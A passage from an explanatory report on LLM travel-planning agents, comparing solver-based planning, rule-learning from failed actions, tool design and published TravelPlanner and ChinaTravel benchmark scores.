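### What a solver guarantees

Another approach has a separate program, called a solver, do the scheduling. The language model translates the request and the data into formulas, and the solver searches for a plan that satisfies all of them. TRIP-PAL, a 2024 system, divided the work this way, with a language model preparing the travel data and an automated planner arranging the trip.

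The December trip shows how it works. Let *x* be 1 if the four friends take a particular outbound flight and 0 if they don't, and let *s* be the number of seats left on it. Let *y* be 1 if they visit a particular museum on Monday, and *o* be 1 if that museum is open on Mondays. The formulas would include:

- exactly one outbound flight has *x* = 1
- 4*x* ≤ *s* for every outbound flight
- at least one museum has *y* = 1
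- *y* ≤ *o* for every museum
- total cost < 6,000 yuan

For the cheapest flight, the second formula becomes 4*x* ≤ 2, so *x* must be 0. For the main museum, *o* is 0, so *y* must be 0. The solver must therefore choose another flight and another museum. If no combination fits the budget, it can report that the request is impossible.

If the language model leaves out the seat formula, however, the cheapest flight satisfies the remaining formulas, and the solver may well choose it. Leaving out a constraint enlarges the set of plans the solver accepts, so the omission never makes the solver fail. The guarantee therefore covers only the formulas, and the quality of the plan still depends on the translation and the data. A flight record that reads "Limited", for example, doesn't supply a value for *s*.

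*CRAFT* (2026), a route-planning system, makes a similar criticism of earlier designs whose solvers support a fixed set of constraints. A language model lets users phrase their requests freely, but it can't make such a solver handle a condition its designers left out. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) measures a related problem, "drift", as the share of outputs that a solver accepts but that fail a separate check of their meaning.

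On TravelPlanner, one solver-based method reached 93.9% with GPT-4, but *ATLAS* objects that the method's designers had built the benchmark's constraints into it in advance. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reran the method, which delivered a plan for 90% of tasks. All of those plans passed every commonsense check, including the minimum stay, but only 85% of tasks got a plan that also met all the user's requirements. This reverses the pattern in DeepPlanning. The method broke no unstated rules because it returned a plan only if the plan met them all, but it sometimes violated stated requirements, probably through errors in translating them for the solver.

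### Solvers after a cancellation

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that measures the translation step almost directly. It uses 500 cases, each an itinerary based on TREK with one flight, hotel or attraction made unavailable. In 375 cases a valid repair existed. In the other 125, the user insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the right response was to refuse. A language model extracted the requirements in a single call, and the same solver, Z3, did the planning each time.

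| Model that extracted the requirements, September 2026 | Valid repairs | Correct refusals | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1% | 68.0% | 84.6% |

Since the solver never changed, the differences come from the language models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system failed to refuse 40 of the 125 impossible requests. Most likely, the model dropped the required hotel from its list, so the solver could book another one.

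These success rates are much higher than agents usually achieve, partly because each case names the unavailable item, so the system doesn't have to discover that a hotel is full. The test therefore supports using solvers to fix poor scheduling, but provides little evidence about whether they help agents find facts they would otherwise miss.

Replanning from scratch also discards much of the original plan, which pass rates don't measure. The solver kept only about 65% of the original arrangements and made 6.6 changes on average. IPyHOPPER, a repair program that uses no language model, succeeded in 96.8% of cases, kept 92.7% of the plan and made one change on average. Repairing the plan is clearly better for a traveller with non-refundable bookings.

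### Learning a rule from a failed action

Some rules are not recorded anywhere, and an agent learns of them only when an action fails. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes TTExplore, a system built for such cases. One model, the actor, carries out the task. Every six steps, a second model, the thinker, reads the history of actions and results, guesses which hidden rule explains the failures and proposes a new plan.

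In the simulated household ALFWorld, for example, an agent that tries to pick up a second object may get only the reply "Nothing happened". Without the thinker, the agent may repeat the action until it runs out of steps. The thinker can infer that the agent can hold only one object at a time and instruct the actor to put the first one down.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model, the thinker, to advise another model, the actor, and rewarded the thinker when the actor made progress after its advice. Across five text-based simulations, none of them about travel, the average progress score rose from 27.8 to 46.7 with LLaMA3-8B as the actor and from 40.9 to 54.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. Most of LLaMA3-8B's gain came from the training, since advice from an untrained model of the same size as the thinker raised its score by only 2.5 points. On a set of formal planning puzzles, however, Qwen2.5-7B's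 score fell from 25.4 to 20.9 with the trained thinker.

A booking agent could use the same method when a site returns an error. If it tries to buy four seats on a flight that has two, the site refuses the purchase, and the agent learns the limit without losing money. But many mistakes produce no error. An agent can add a free museum to an itinerary without booking anything, so no site rejects the visit if it is impossible. An airline will also sell four outbound tickets to people who have no way home. If the agent buys non-refundable tickets at 650 yuan each and then finds that every return flight is full, it has discovered the problem only after spending 2,600 yuan.

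In the paper's simulated tests, taking the best of five complete attempts gave an average score of 66.3, against 55.5 for a single attempt with TTExplore. Retries are free in a simulator, but a real traveler would have to pay for all five trips. Chen and colleagues designed TTExplore to work within a single attempt for this reason, but even one attempt includes failed actions, and some of those are irreversible in a real booking.

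An agent doesn't need trial and error to find closing days and seat counts. TTExplore infers general rules, but a museum's record already contains the specific values. An agent should look these values up before it acts, and experiment only to find conditions that the site doesn't publish.

### Giving the agent better tools

Tools can do some of the filtering and comparing that agents do badly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a broad version of this idea, called OaK, in *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology*. OaK organises the travel data into linked records, which the agent can access only through purpose-built functions for looking up, filtering and combining them.

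OaK raised the TravelPlanner pass rate from ReAct's 15.3% to 55.9% with DeepSeek-v4-flash, and from 4.5% to 19.7% with the older GPT-4o mini. MemP, which reuses procedures from earlier successful runs, reached 51.5% with the same DeepSeek model, only 4.4 points below OaK. OaK refines its functions on training tasks, using the benchmark's scores as feedback, so some of the functions may encode TravelPlanner's rules. A travel company could do the same for its own booking rules, but it would need examples of trips that had gone wrong.

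Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, ran the closest experiment on DeepPlanning. They let a language model rewrite the harness around two small Qwen models, keeping a change only if scores did not fall. On 72 tasks not used in the rewriting, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.16 to 0.30 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.32 to 0.44 for Qwen3.5-9B.

The smaller model's score on those 72 tasks fell by 0.09 without three new tools, including one that checked whether a plan was complete and one that sorted flights by time. The larger model never called the new tools it was offered, and removing four rules that blocked certain actions made no measurable difference to it. A checking tool only helps if the agent calls it, which is a good reason to build checks into the search and booking tools it has to use anyway.

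Most of the smaller model's gain came from delivering a plan more often, in 90% of runs instead of 55%. Its plans were hardly better on the tasks it could already complete, so the new harness probably did little to reduce missed closing days.

Additional training did more for the quality of plans. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 98 of its own best runs, and its score with the original harness rose from 0.32 to 0.45. Poor plans with no loop, blocked action or unsupported claims to explain them fell from 28% to 5% of runs. A control model trained on the same runs with the answers shuffled did worse than the model with no additional training, so the content of the examples mattered. The results don't separate mistakes about closing days from other mistakes in those plans.

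They also suggest that agents don't always need the many tool calls that accompanied high DeepPlanning scores in January. With an improved harness, Kimi K3 scored 0.45 instead of 0.40 and took 10 steps per task instead of 23, although the researchers don't estimate the noise in that comparison.

### Four changes to booking tools

The four more specific changes below are based on the errors in the December trip. They are proposals, and neither OaK nor the DeepPlanning experiment tested them separately.

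| Proposed change | Effect on the December trip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search filters for date and party size | The results leave out the flight with two seats and the museum that closes on Mondays | The agent can't see options that a small change would make possible |
| Warnings beside results | The museum's entry carries the note "closed on 14 December" | The agent may still ignore the note |
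| Rejection of invalid bookings | The site refuses to sell four tickets for two seats | A museum without dated tickets has nothing to reject |
| Fresh availability check before payment | The agent sees that four seats have become two | Someone else may buy the seats between the check and the payment |

Filters would save the agent the most work, because it would no longer have to read the field or compare it with the trip. The lodging search in HiMAP-Travel already returns only places that can hold the whole party, but the sequential system in the matched comparison had the same tool, so the results don't show how much it helps. A filter can also hide workable options. If the friends would happily split up and take two flights, a search for four seats on one flight won't show that option.

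A warning keeps the option visible and explains the problem. It is promising because pointing out the relevant fact helped models on both the car-wash puzzles and LiveGeo. But a tool can warn about the right day only if it receives the date of the visit, so DeepPlanning's attraction search would first need a date field.

Rejection and rechecking work best with temporary holds. The agent would reserve the flights and hotel, confirm that every part of the trip still fits together, and only then pay. HiMAP-Travel's planners can undo their choices this way, but its design assumes that releasing a hold costs nothing. If a site charges for holds or they expire quickly, the agent has to settle the uncertain parts of the trip before reserving anything.

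### What the current TravelPlanner scores measure

By late 2026, published TravelPlanner scores ranged from about a third of tasks to more than nine in ten.

| System and model | Published | Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 | Test | 35.0% |
| HiMAP-Travel, Qwen3-8B | March 2026 | Test | 52.7% |
| Behavior Forest, DeepSeek-V3 | April 2026 | Validation | 91.7% |
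| OaK, DeepSeek-v4-flash | August 2026 | Not specified here | 55.9% |

The newest result, though not the highest, comes from *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (November 2026), which reported that revising its drafts raised the pass rate from 25% to 35% in one experiment and from 20% to 45% in another. All four rates are multiples of five, which suggests small samples. None of these systems used the strongest models of late 2026, so the differences mostly reflect methods and older models.

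Behavior Forest gives each part of the trip its own decision structure, containing only that part's constraints, and then coordinates the parts to respect shared limits such as the budget. Without the coordination, its pass rate fell from 91.7% to 75.6%. When the agent received all the data and didn't have to search, the pass rate was 94.4%, 2.7 points higher than with searching.

Its published results for individual checks show where the improvement came from. The table compares it with PMC, which passed 30.0% of the tasks in the same tests, and averages the rates for easy, medium and hard tasks.

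| Check | PMC | Behavior Forest | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 42.8% | 93.9% | 51.1 |
| Every item exists in the sandbox | 69.4% | 100.0% | 30.6 |
| No key information missing | 72.8% | 96.7% | 23.9 |
| Minimum stay | 88.9% | 92.8% | 3.9 |

The gains are largest in the user's requirements and in avoiding invented entries. Besides the budget, the rates for room type, house rules, cuisine and transport rose by about 30 to 39 points on the tasks where they applied. On hard tasks, Behavior Forest did slightly worse than PMC on the minimum stay, at 86.7% against 90.0%. Even these small differences are uncertain, because another table in the paper shows 90.0% of the hard plans passing all the commonsense checks, which is impossible if only 86.7% passed the minimum-stay check. A TravelPlanner score can therefore rise from 30% to over 90% with almost no progress on the minimum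 stay, the benchmark's one environmental constraint.

ChinaTravel is a better test because its data include opening hours. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* reports ChinaTravel pass rates of 85.0% on easy tasks, 77.8% on medium tasks and 68.8% on requests written by real people. A method that combines a language model with symbolic planning reached 61.7%, 66.0% and 41.6%, and ReAct stayed below 2% on all three. On the requests from real people, 20.0% of Behavior Forest's plans still broke at least one environmental rule, such as those on opening hours or travel between places.
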